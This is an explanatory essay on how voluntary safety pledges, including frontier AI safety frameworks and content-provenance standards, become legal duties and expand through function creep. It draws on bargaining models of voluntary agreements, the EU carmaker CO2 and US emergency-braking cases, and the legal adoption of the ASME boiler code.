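# How Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Become Legal Requirements, and When Their Scope Expands

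## Voluntary commitments, legal mandates and function creep

A voluntary safety commitment is a promise or standard that no law requires a company to adopt. A mandate is a legal duty, with a penalty or other legal consequence for breach. Many safety rules began as voluntary commitments and later became mandates. For instance, American mechanical engineers wrote their boiler code as a private standard, and most US states later made it law. Hardening is the process by which all or part of a voluntary commitment gains legal force.

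Function creep is a different process, in which a company or government creates a system or rule for a stated purpose and, over the years, people use it for other purposes without fully debating whether they should. Legal mandates can make this easier, because a law that requires companies to keep a system running also keeps it available for new uses. But a pledge can become law without expanding in scope, and a database can gain new users even if no law requires it to exist.

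### Two AI schemes partway into law

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. Its core is the if-then commitment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a protocol that triggers set responses when a model reaches a predefined level of capability. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and add safeguards before release if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the main developers track three risks: cyberattacks, biological harm and the automation of AI research. The same paper reports a count by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, across twelve published policies. Nine contained the capability thresholds that if-then commitments depend on, and three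 did not. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some accountability mechanism. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while NVIDIA and Cohere stress risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophes. Many of these frameworks follow from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and laws in California and the European Union now require parts of the frameworks.

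Content provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and how it was changed. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the standard attaches a record to the file and signs it cryptographically, so that software can detect later tampering. Users see the record as "Content Credentials". The signature shows who vouched for the record, not whether the picture is truthful. The record is also easy to lose, since a screenshot does not include it. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, through small adjustments to pixels or sound that software can detect but people do not notice. It can survive a screenshot, but it usually holds far less information than the record, and heavy editing may erase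 it.

### Degrees of bindingness

Between a company's bare promise and a legal duty lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Degree | Example | If a company departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023 | Mainly criticism |
| Shared standard | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI | Loss of certification, or of standing with partners |
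| Standard that earns legal protection | A European standard recognised under the EU's AI Act: authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers | The company must show compliance another way |
| Duty to disclose | California's SB 53, under which frontier developers must publish how they govern and reduce risk | Penalties for failing to publish |
| Duty to act | China's measures on labelling AI-generated content | Penalties for failing to label |

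The top two rows are soft law, meaning norms that set expectations for conduct but cannot be directly enforced by governments. Soft law includes more than corporate promises. *Soft law 2.0*, a review by researchers at Arizona State University, found 634 soft-law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, and governments had initiated about a third of them. The legal scholar Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, traces most of soft law's faults to the lack of direct enforcement. Well-behaved companies join and others do not, some use a programme to appear to be dealing with a problem, and the wording is often too general for anyone to measure compliance.

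Another weakness of a unilateral pledge is that its author can rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in 2023 to 3.4 in 2026, including two from April 2026. Revisions don't necessarily weaken a policy, and a policy on a technology that changes every few months needs them, but nobody outside the company had to agree to any of the nine versions. Joint commitments are not necessarily firmer. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework.

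The word "act" in a document's title also doesn't determine how binding it is. Japan's parliament passed an AI statute in 2025 that encourages businesses to cooperate but, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, imposes no penalty on those that do not. For companies, it works much like the soft law in the top two rows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes SB 53, also a statute, as requiring developers to share their governance and risk-mitigation practices. This is a real duty, but it is weaker than a requirement that those practices be good.

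A single ladder is a simplification, because several things vary at once. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three of them. Obligation is whether a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far it gives third parties the authority to interpret it, apply it and settle disputes. Each is a matter of degree and can change independently of the others. The paper is about agreements between states, but the distinctions also apply fairly well to companies.

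Precision is the easiest to misread, because a more precise rule does not always constrain people more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go at 50 mph and take "slowly" to mean 10 mph less than usual. A sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them more than a 55 mph limit would. But vagueness usually lets people interpret a rule in their own favour, particularly when no outsider has the authority to interpret it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median. If a legislature orders companies to follow such frameworks, it raises the level of obligation without making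 the commitments more precise.

Hardening means moving down the table, towards a duty to act, and it is often partial. A legislature may make the reporting part of an industry code mandatory and leave the rest voluntary, or sometimes adopt only the code's ideas. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and rights back to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. The resemblance is good evidence that the drafters drew on the guidelines, but weaker evidence that the guidelines made the law more likely, since legislators worried about AI might have passed something similar without them.

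Legislatures can also repeal or delay legal duties, and companies can withdraw pledges. One level of government can try to undo another's mandates. Pasqua notes, for example, that a US executive order of 11 December 2025 sought to limit states' authority to regulate AI, at a time when states were passing most of the country's AI laws.

### Koops's analysis of function creep

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", nearly always as a criticism, but the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that none had analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in a data-processing system's "proper activity".

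A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it could do. The note *function creep*, from a digital-ethics course in Utrecht, illustrates this with a hammer, whose function is to hit nails. Someone could also crush a skull with it, but that is not one of its functions. By the same reasoning, a clerk who looks up a neighbour in a police database misuses it without changing what it is for. Function creep begins when a new activity becomes an accepted part of the system's function.

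Arif Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* mentions systems that control workers' access to company grounds and that employers later use to track attendance or check whether people are wearing face masks. In a hypothetical case, a gate logs each badge it reads, for security. Someone in payroll asks for the log to settle a dispute about hours, then asks for it every month, and after a year managers are ranking staff by arrival time. Each request only gave more people access to an existing log, but together they turned a system for keeping strangers out into one for measuring employees.

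Koops calls such a change "imperceptibly transformative" because it looks like more of the same but is a change of kind. It need not be secret, since the staff in the example could have received a memo at every step and still not noticed what the steps added up to. Nobody treated the change as a transformation, so nobody debated it as one, which is why it remains open to dispute.

This also separates function creep from innovation. Engineers transform systems all the time, and people mostly approve. In the abstract of an earlier preprint of the article, Koops writes that with creep, people have not sufficiently recognised the change as transformative and therefore as something they need to discuss. If the employer had announced that the gate would now measure attendance, consulted the staff and defended the plan, the result might have been the same gate, log and rankings, but it would not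 have been function creep. Whether the new use is harmful is a separate question. A parliament that votes after open debate to give the police access to a medical database may be making a terrible mistake, but the change is not function creep because it was openly discussed.

Some writers define function creep more strictly than Koops does. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) cites Koops but describes creep as expansion "without an explicit decision", a condition that Koops's definition does not contain. The difference is important for law, where nearly everything happens by explicit decision. If legislators expanded a statute through ten amendments, passing each as a small adjustment and never debating their combined effect, the expansion could count as function creep under Koops's definition but not under the stricter one.

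Kornweitz makes the more basic objection that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. New uses are therefore normal, and calling them "creep" suggests that somebody once had the system under control. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) support the factual part of this objection in *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research*, observing that reuse of data collected for other purposes is now ordinary in their field. But a routine change can still go undiscussed, so its frequency does not count against Koops's definition. The objection is stronger where nobody fixed a purpose, because then there is no proper activity to depart from. Koops's concept works best for systems whose makers wrote down at the start what they were for. Frontier frameworks and provenance standards both meet that condition fairly well.

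Kornweitz also describes a case that the definition does not cover. The UN's World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analytics company with ties to US intelligence. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would now take them for American informants. Palantir had no access to the personal data, according to the Programme, and the system did nothing new, but the possibility of a new use was enough to put people at risk.

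The usual legal remedy is a purpose limit, which confines a system, its data or a rule to a stated use. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whoever collects personal data must specify the purpose and may not process the data further in a way incompatible with it. Kornweitz doubts that this achieves much, because it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the limit. Koops proposes that those responsible for a system regularly check what it now does and, if its function has crept, argue openly for the change or make it more acceptable.

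### New uses and new subjects

Koops writes only about data-processing systems, so applying the idea to rules extends the definition. There is some precedent for this. Researchers already complain of "ethics creep", which Adebamowo and colleagues describe as the expansion of ethics review into more activities and contexts. That complaint has the same form, although a review committee is not a data-processing system.

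When a system creeps, it usually stays much the same but people find a new use for it, as with the gate. Police might, for example, begin using signed provenance records to find out who made a video. When a rule creeps, the duty usually stays much the same but covers more companies, products or kinds of harm, as would happen if a testing duty written for the largest AI developers came to bind small ones. Evidence of a new use can be found in who requests the data and why, while evidence of a rule's wider coverage can be found in amendments, thresholds and the way regulators read old words. Because amendments leave a public record, the better candidates for creep in rules are changes that need no vote, such as a size threshold that stays fixed while an industry grows past it.

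The uses of a technical system can also expand when the law that limits them changes. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents in China, considers an authority that is allowed to trace the person behind an agent in cases of serious crime. Over time, the authority might extend its tracing to administrative infractions, civil disputes or routine surveillance. Requiring legal process for every trace helps only while the law keeps the permitted grounds narrow. If the law widens those grounds, the authority can trace people in more cases without any change to the software.

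Safeguard rollbacks are also easily mistaken for function creep. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) describes surveillance powers whose purpose stays largely the same while the safeguards around them weaken, generally after someone has argued that the safeguards made the powers ineffective. A purpose limit would not prevent this, because the function has not expanded.

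### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

People in these debates cite cases where something changed, such as private codes that became law and databases that the police took over. They have much less reason to write about codes that stayed voluntary or databases that were only used for their original purpose. The literature on function creep is especially lopsided because, as Koops found, authors use the term mainly to criticise.

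The size of the distortion depends on how many commitments there were to begin with, which is rarely known. Ten well-documented cases of hardening would be half of a population of 20 but under 2% of a population of 634. The Arizona State database could be a starting point for estimating a rate for AI, but it gives no figure for how many programmes became law. More than 94% of the programmes dated from 2015 to 2019, so most had had little time to become law when they were counted. The list is also uneven, with about 54% of the programmes coming from the United States, Europe or international organisations.

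Famous cases are still good evidence that hardening and creep can happen, and of how they happen. They are more informative when compared with cases that began in similar conditions but ended differently. For example, Australia published eight AI ethics principles in 2019, the same year the EU expert group published its guidelines. The EU went on to pass the AI Act, while Australia, according to Pasqua, followed its principles with more voluntary guidance in October 2025.

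## Why companies make commitments under the threat of legislation

Companies sometimes promise more than the law requires because customers, employees or investors reward them for it, or because they want to prevent a law that would cost them more. The legislative threat is how likely companies think it is that legislators will pass such a law if companies do not act. Most of the theory concerns pollution, because governments and industries signed hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements in the 1990s. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) mentions German energy companies that made pledges under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian agreements that followed threats of a packaging tax. The same reasoning applies to other bargains between governments and industries, such as the 2026 White House accord on AI.

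### The bargaining model

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, set out a simple model that later economists have extended. A regulator wants a company to cut its pollution and offers it a voluntary agreement. If they cannot agree, the regulator asks the legislature for a law, which passes with probability p. In the basic version, neither side can influence p.

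The company compares the cost of the agreement with what it expects to pay if it refuses, which is nothing if the law fails and the full cost of complying if the law passes. It therefore accepts a voluntary effort that costs at most p times the cost of the law it expects, where p is the probability that the law passes. The regulator makes a similar comparison for society as a whole, counting the company's costs as well as the public benefit, and accepts if the agreement's net benefit is at least p times the law's. The two sides then bargain over which level of effort to choose from those they would both accept.

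This example uses made-up numbers. Let a be the amount of effort, such as tonnes of pollution avoided. Voluntary effort costs the company a², while the same effort under a law costs 1.2a², because a company that can choose its own methods will often find cheaper ones. The public benefit is 24a, and the law would require a = 10.

Suppose the law has an even chance of passing, so p = 0.5. It would cost the company 1.2 × 10² = 120, which makes the expected cost of refusing 60. The company will therefore accept any effort for which a² is no more than 60, or up to about 7.7. For society, the law would bring a benefit of 240 at a cost of 120, a net gain of 120, so waiting for it is worth 60 on average. A voluntary effort is worth 24a − a², which reaches 60 when a is about 2.8. Any deal between 2.8 and 7.7 suits both sides. The same calculation gives these ranges for other values of p:

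| Chance of a law (p) | Least effort the regulator would accept | Most effort the company would accept | Expected effort from waiting for a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 9 |

Segerson and Miceli found that with a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, partly because voluntary effort costs less than legally required effort and partly because a deal removes uncertainty. If legislation has a 50% chance of passing (p = 0.5), a guaranteed effort of 5 costs the company 25, while gambling between no effort and a legal requirement of 10 costs it 60 on average. Society gains 95 from the guaranteed effort and an average of 60 from the gamble. Even if effort cost the same under a law, the gamble would cost the company 50 on average, because each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before.

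The regulator in the example would accept an effort of 2.8 even though waiting for a law would produce 5 on average. This is reasonable for a regulator who counts the company's costs. An environmental group that cared only about pollution would reject anything below 5, and could fairly complain that the deal had replaced a better law. So an agreement that both sides sign may still achieve less than the threatened law would have.

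### Weak threats and bargaining power

When p falls to 0.1, even a skilled regulator cannot negotiate the company above 3.5, about a third of what the law would require. To get the full 10 voluntarily, the regulator would need p to be at least 0.83. This supports a view that *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) attributes to several scholars, that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat. But weak threats are still useful. At p = 0.1, a good negotiator could get more than three times the effort expected from waiting for legislation, because the first units of effort cost the company so little.

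Bargaining power determines where in the range the deal falls. At p = 0.5, the company will offer 2.8 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, while the regulator will demand 7.7 if it can make one. That gap is larger than the one between the company's limits at p = 0.5 and p = 0.1. A company with all the bargaining power would promise less under a serious threat (2.8) than a company with no bargaining power would under a remote one (3.5). It is therefore risky to infer how much a company feared a law from how ambitious its pledge was.

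Some voluntary programmes arise with almost no threat of legislation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) describes how the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993 and withdrew it after a large lobbying campaign. Later that year, the administration launched a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. None of the environmental officials whom Lyon and Maxwell interviewed mentioned legislative threats as important in creating such programmes. They said the Environmental Protection Agency typically used voluntary programmes where it had no legal authority to act. Johnson & Johnson joined several mainly for the government's technical advice, software and case studies. With p near zero, the bargaining model predicts that companies will do only what costs them almost nothing. Improvements such as efficient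 lighting, which can pay for themselves, fit that prediction.

### Free riders and companies that want rivals bound

A law usually applies to a whole industry, so if a few companies do enough to prevent it, the others benefit without doing anything. Dawson and Segerson illustrate this with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16, and will tax both companies $4 a unit if they don't make the cut voluntarily. If they split the cut equally, each earns $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84, while the other still earns $100. If neither acts, the tax leaves each with $64.

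Each company would rather let the other make the cut, since it would earn $100 instead of $96. But if the other refuses, making the whole cut alone is still better than paying the tax, so exactly one company takes part. The industry meets the target, but at a higher cost than necessary, because one large cut costs more than two small ones. If the regulator asks for a deeper cut, to 12 units, a lone participant earns only $36, no more than it would under the tax, and the agreement may collapse. An agreement can therefore succeed with partial participation, but this becomes less likely as the target becomes more demanding.

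One company in this example might want a law. A rule ordering each company to emit no more than 8 units would leave both with $96. The company that had been cutting emissions alone would gain $12, and the free rider would lose $4. A company that has already made a voluntary commitment may therefore lobby legislators to impose it on its competitors, in which case part of the legislative threat comes from inside the industry. The basic model leaves this out because it treats any law as a cost that companies want to avoid.

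If the regulator insists that every company sign, the free-rider problem shrinks but the most reluctant company gains influence. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) calls this the "toughest firm principle", under which the company that resists environmental control most aggressively essentially determines the outcome. An industry-wide agreement may therefore be weaker than one that covers only willing companies.

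### Early self-regulation and delay

In practice, regulators can influence the probability of legislation, p, by gathering evidence and persuading legislators, which gives companies a reason to act before anyone negotiates with them. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) models a company that first cuts some pollution on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and, if this fails, decides how hard to push for a law. The more the company has already done, the less a law would add, so the regulator will put less effort into getting one.

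Suppose, in the same example, that raising the chance of a law to p costs the regulator 120p². If the company has done nothing, a law would be worth 120, and the regulator does best by raising p to 0.5. If the company has already made an effort of 4, society has a net benefit of 80 from it, so a law would add only 40, and the regulator does best by raising p to only about 0.17. The early effort therefore lowers the company's expected cost of refusing a deal from 60 to about 33, and the most effort it would agree to from 7.7 to 5.8.

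Fleckinger and Glachant found that this tactic helps a company only when the regulator is a strong negotiator, because a company that expects to get its way in the negotiations has no need to weaken the threat first. Their result also assumes that the company and the regulator can negotiate. If the regulator can only legislate, early self-regulation is good for society, because some of the work gets done even if the law doesn't pass. If the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not whether it passes, early self-regulation makes no difference to social welfare. The model therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of early pledges in some circumstances, but not in general.

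A company may also sign an agreement and not keep it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost no voluntary environmental agreements are legally binding, so the regulator can punish a broken promise only by going back to the legislature. That takes years, and companies care less about distant costs than immediate ones. In his model, a company keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the later law, discounted for the delay. A company that discounts the future heavily might sign with no intention of complying, to postpone the law.

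Keeping the threat in place after it has worked is also important. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study farmers who face a tax only if water pollution exceeds a set limit. If the threat expired once the limit was met, farmers who could easily undo their improvements would stop making any effort in the next period. The regulator therefore has to renew the threat every period, even though it never imposes the tax if the farmers keep meeting the limit.

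### The European carmakers' CO2 agreement

In 1998 ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers made similar agreements. The EU's goal was 120 g/km, so the Commission settled for less than it wanted, as the model predicts for a regulator that cannot be sure of getting a law passed.

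The carmakers missed the target. Average CO2 emissions from new cars sold in the EU fell from about 186 g/km in 1995 to about 154 g/km in 2008, roughly 70% of the promised cut. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because European buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less CO2. In 2007, a year before the deadline, the Commission announced that it would propose a law. Regulation 443/2009 set an average of 130 g/km for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It charged manufacturers for each gram per kilometre over their targets, multiplied by the number of cars they sold.

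This is close to what the theory predicts when a threat is real but slow. The 1998 target applied to the industry's average, so a carmaker that did little could hope that others would make up the difference. The regulation removed most of this incentive by giving each manufacturer its own target. But the law did not apply in full until 2015, 17 years after the pledge. At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a year, a cost 17 years away counts for only 44% of its face value. The case shows how an industry could fall well short of its target and still gain more than a decade without a binding limit, though it does not prove that any carmaker signed in bad faith.

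### Automatic emergency braking in the United States

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. In 2016, twenty carmakers pledged to fit AEB to at least 95% of their vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and to the same share of those weighing up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. The pledge was brokered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers.

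All twenty automakers met the first target, and according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), Stellantis completed the second by fitting AEB to all its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026. Free riding was harder than under the European CO2 target because this target applied to each company separately and outsiders could easily check it by counting cars. The target was also much less demanding, since a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both.

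Carmakers also had reasons other than the threat of legislation to install AEB. IIHS publishes safety ratings that buyers consult, and the pledge used the same performance standard as one of those ratings. When IIHS introduced harder tests, manufacturers improved their systems beyond what they had promised. Their success in meeting the pledge is therefore weak evidence that the threat of legislation motivated them.

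Keeping the pledge did not prevent a law. In November 2021, before the first deadline, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA could not promise that Congress would not seek a law, and members had been introducing bills on AEB since 2020. In the simplest version of the bargaining model, the regulator can make that promise, so an agreement ends the matter. The pledge may even have made a law easier to pass by showing that carmakers could fit AEB to nearly every car at a bearable cost. Fleckinger and Glachant describe the opposite effect, in which early action weakens the case for legislating.

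NHTSA's 2024 rule is far stricter than the pledge. It requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, sued in January 2025 to overturn it. The Alliance's *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) presented the voluntary commitment as background to the case. A week later NHTSA said it was reconsidering the rule, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), which quoted the Alliance calling the requirements "practically impossible with available technology".

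As of 6 December 2026 the rule still stands, and large carmakers must comply from 1 September 2029. On 24 November, however, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. This is still only a proposal, despite the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and the public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the core requirements are practicable and how often cars brake when they shouldn't.

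NHTSA argues that the technology has progressed less than expected, citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure shows how widely carmakers have adopted the technology, but it includes systems that meet only the pledge's low standard, so it doesn't show that most cars could pass the new tests. The group's better argument is that the 2024 rule already gave carmakers more than five years to prepare.

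The delay also shows how hard it is for a company to estimate the burden of a threatened law. In the worked example, the law would require an effort of 10, and the only uncertainty was whether it would pass. A carmaker deciding in 2016 whether to join the pledge would also have had to guess how strict an eventual rule would be and when it would apply. Ten years later, NHTSA is still reconsidering both.

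## How laws adopt private standards and company-written plans

Many regulators build rules around something that industry has written. They can require companies to follow a private standard, give legal credit to those that follow it, or require each company to write its own safety plan and follow it. NHTSA, by contrast, designed its own braking tests instead of adopting the one in the carmakers' pledge.

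| Technique | Who writes the details | What a company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A private standards body | Follow the standard | State boiler rules in the US |
| Presumption of conformity | A standards body, at the European Commission's request | Meet the law's general requirements, by following the standard or in another way | EU toy safety rules |
| Mandatory company plan | Each company | Write a plan, follow it and let inspectors check it | US meat plants |

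### The boiler code

Engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880, when 159 boilers exploded in the United States. More than 2,000 exploded over the society's first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, as factories installed more boilers and ran them at higher pressures. Congress had regulated steamboat boilers since 1838, but *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) lists those laws among regulations that failed to prevent harm. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no state had a legal code for boilers until after a March 1905 accident in Brockton, Massachusetts, in which a boiler shot through three floors and the roof of a shoe factory and 58 people died.

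Massachusetts published boiler rules in 1908. Ohio and Michigan then wrote their own, and a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, by Cook, California's principal pressure-vessel engineer, describes this as difficult and expensive for manufacturers. A committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a uniform code in 1911 and published it in 1915. The committee said it had tried to avoid hardship for users and manufacturers by not "departing too widely from present practice". Some manufacturers still objected to limits on steam pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of spreading "propaganda for state control of boiler design".

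The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) turned ASME's boiler code into law with little drafting. One order made the 1914 edition part of the state's rules, with changes only for boilers already in use. Another allowed new boilers without ASME's stamp only if two inspectors had examined them and they had a factor of safety of at least six. The factor of safety is the pressure that would burst a boiler divided by the highest pressure at which it may run. ASME's factor for new boilers was five, so the pressure limit for an unstamped boiler of the same strength was about 17% lower. Manufacturers could still build boilers that didn't follow the code, but their customers would get less power from the same amount of steel.

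Western manufacturers feared that eastern companies would take over the market, but Cook reports that California's largest boilermaker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. Those three years began in 1917, so wartime demand may explain much of the increase. State rules also still differed. In a comparison of state rules from about 1921, Cook lists seven states that used ASME's factor for new boilers, while Massachusetts kept its own rules. For one common type of boiler more than 20 years old, Ohio required a factor of 4.5 and California required 5.5.

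The states that adopted the code also gained a role in running it. In 1916, according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*, the society formed a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. Three years later, chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which its founder, Ohio's chief inspector, called the "enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee". The description was accurate, since engineers on a private committee were writing most of what these public officials enforced. By the early 2000s, ASME reported that 49 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the code, which had grown to more than 16,000 pages.

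### Static and dynamic references

The federal government also prefers private standards. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out this preference in a policy document called Circular A-119, and Congress then put it into law with the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (OMB, 1998). The Act made the preference a legal requirement for agencies, though not for companies. It says agencies "shall use" technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies (quoted in OMB's *Federal Use of Standards*). These bodies have open and balanced membership, due process and a right of appeal, and they decide by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. Agencies may depart from the preference if no such standard exists, or if using one would be unlawful or impractical, for example because it would be less effective (OMB, 2016).

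To incorporate a standard, an agency names the document and its edition in a regulation, and the Office of the Federal Register approves the reference. The standard then becomes binding even though the regulation does not reprint it. Federal regulations contain more than 23,000 such references to private standards, according to Bremer (2019), in *Technical Standards Meet Administrative Law*, though several can be to the same standard. Readers may have to buy a standard from the organisation that wrote it or visit a government reading room, usually in Washington. California printed the whole boiler code in its 1917 orders, but in 1925 it referred readers to a special edition that cost $1.30 plus postage.

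A static reference adopts one edition of a standard, while a dynamic reference also adopts later amendments. Federal agencies can use only static references, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) states that future revisions "are not included". State law is more varied. The Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), a bill, told the state's boiler board to keep its rules as close as practicable to the ASME code and its amendments. This is close to a dynamic reference, though the board still had to issue the rules. A fully dynamic reference keeps the law up to date, but it also lets a private committee change people's legal duties without any public official's approval. Some state courts have struck down such references for that reason.

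Static references avoid this problem but tie the law to one edition of the standard. ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which applies the code to American nuclear plants, adopted the 2021 edition in a rule that took effect on 30 September 2024 (NRC, 2024), when the 2023 edition was already out. In February 2026 the NRC proposed adopting the 2023 edition (NRC, *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers*, 2026), but it apparently had not done so by late August (NRC, *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10*, 2026). The law was therefore still about two editions behind ASME's current code, even though the NRC has updated this reference for decades and sits on ASME's committees.

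Updating takes so long because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them before it can change even the edition date cited in a rule. Some agencies face longer procedures. Presenters at workshops described in *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) said that a US workplace safety rule goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that some agencies cope by choosing not to penalise companies for following a newer edition that is at least as good as the old one. This is sensible, but it leaves companies relying on an official's discretion. Delay can also waste money. The NRC estimates that adopting the 2023 edition would save it and the industry a combined $9.5 million to $11.7 million.

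The one advantage of slow adoption is that it gives the regulator time to disagree with parts of a standard. The NRC attaches conditions to provisions it considers too weak and waives some it considers needlessly strict. It also has to justify any part it leaves out.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI mainly through private standards because standards bodies can respond to technical change faster than legislators can. The freezing problem largely removes that advantage if an agency incorporates one edition and takes three years to adopt the next. Boiler design changes slowly enough for an old edition to remain useful, but a test for AI models could be obsolete within months. Regulators face the same difficulty with telephone caller authentication, where US law requires carriers to use an industry standard that engineers are still revising.

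### Presumption of conformity in the EU

European product law leaves companies more choice over whether to follow a standard. Legislators write general safety requirements, for example that a toy must not poison the child who plays with it. The European Commission then asks a European standards body to work out the technical details, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities presume that a product made to this "harmonised" standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another design, but must prove that it is just as compliant. The alternatives are "often costly", according to Johansen's *When the technical meets the political*, so many companies treat the voluntary standard as compulsory.

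In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such standards are "part of the law of the Union". The Irish Supreme Court had referred the question in a case about a youth centre in Dublin, which cracked when pyrite in the crushed rock under its foundations swelled. The builder sued the supplier of the rock, and their contract referred to a harmonised standard. A private body had drafted the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it.

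The Court also held that the presumption did not settle whether the rock was of acceptable quality under Irish contract law. A company that follows a harmonised standard is therefore protected under the EU law that the standard supports, but may still lose a lawsuit on other grounds.

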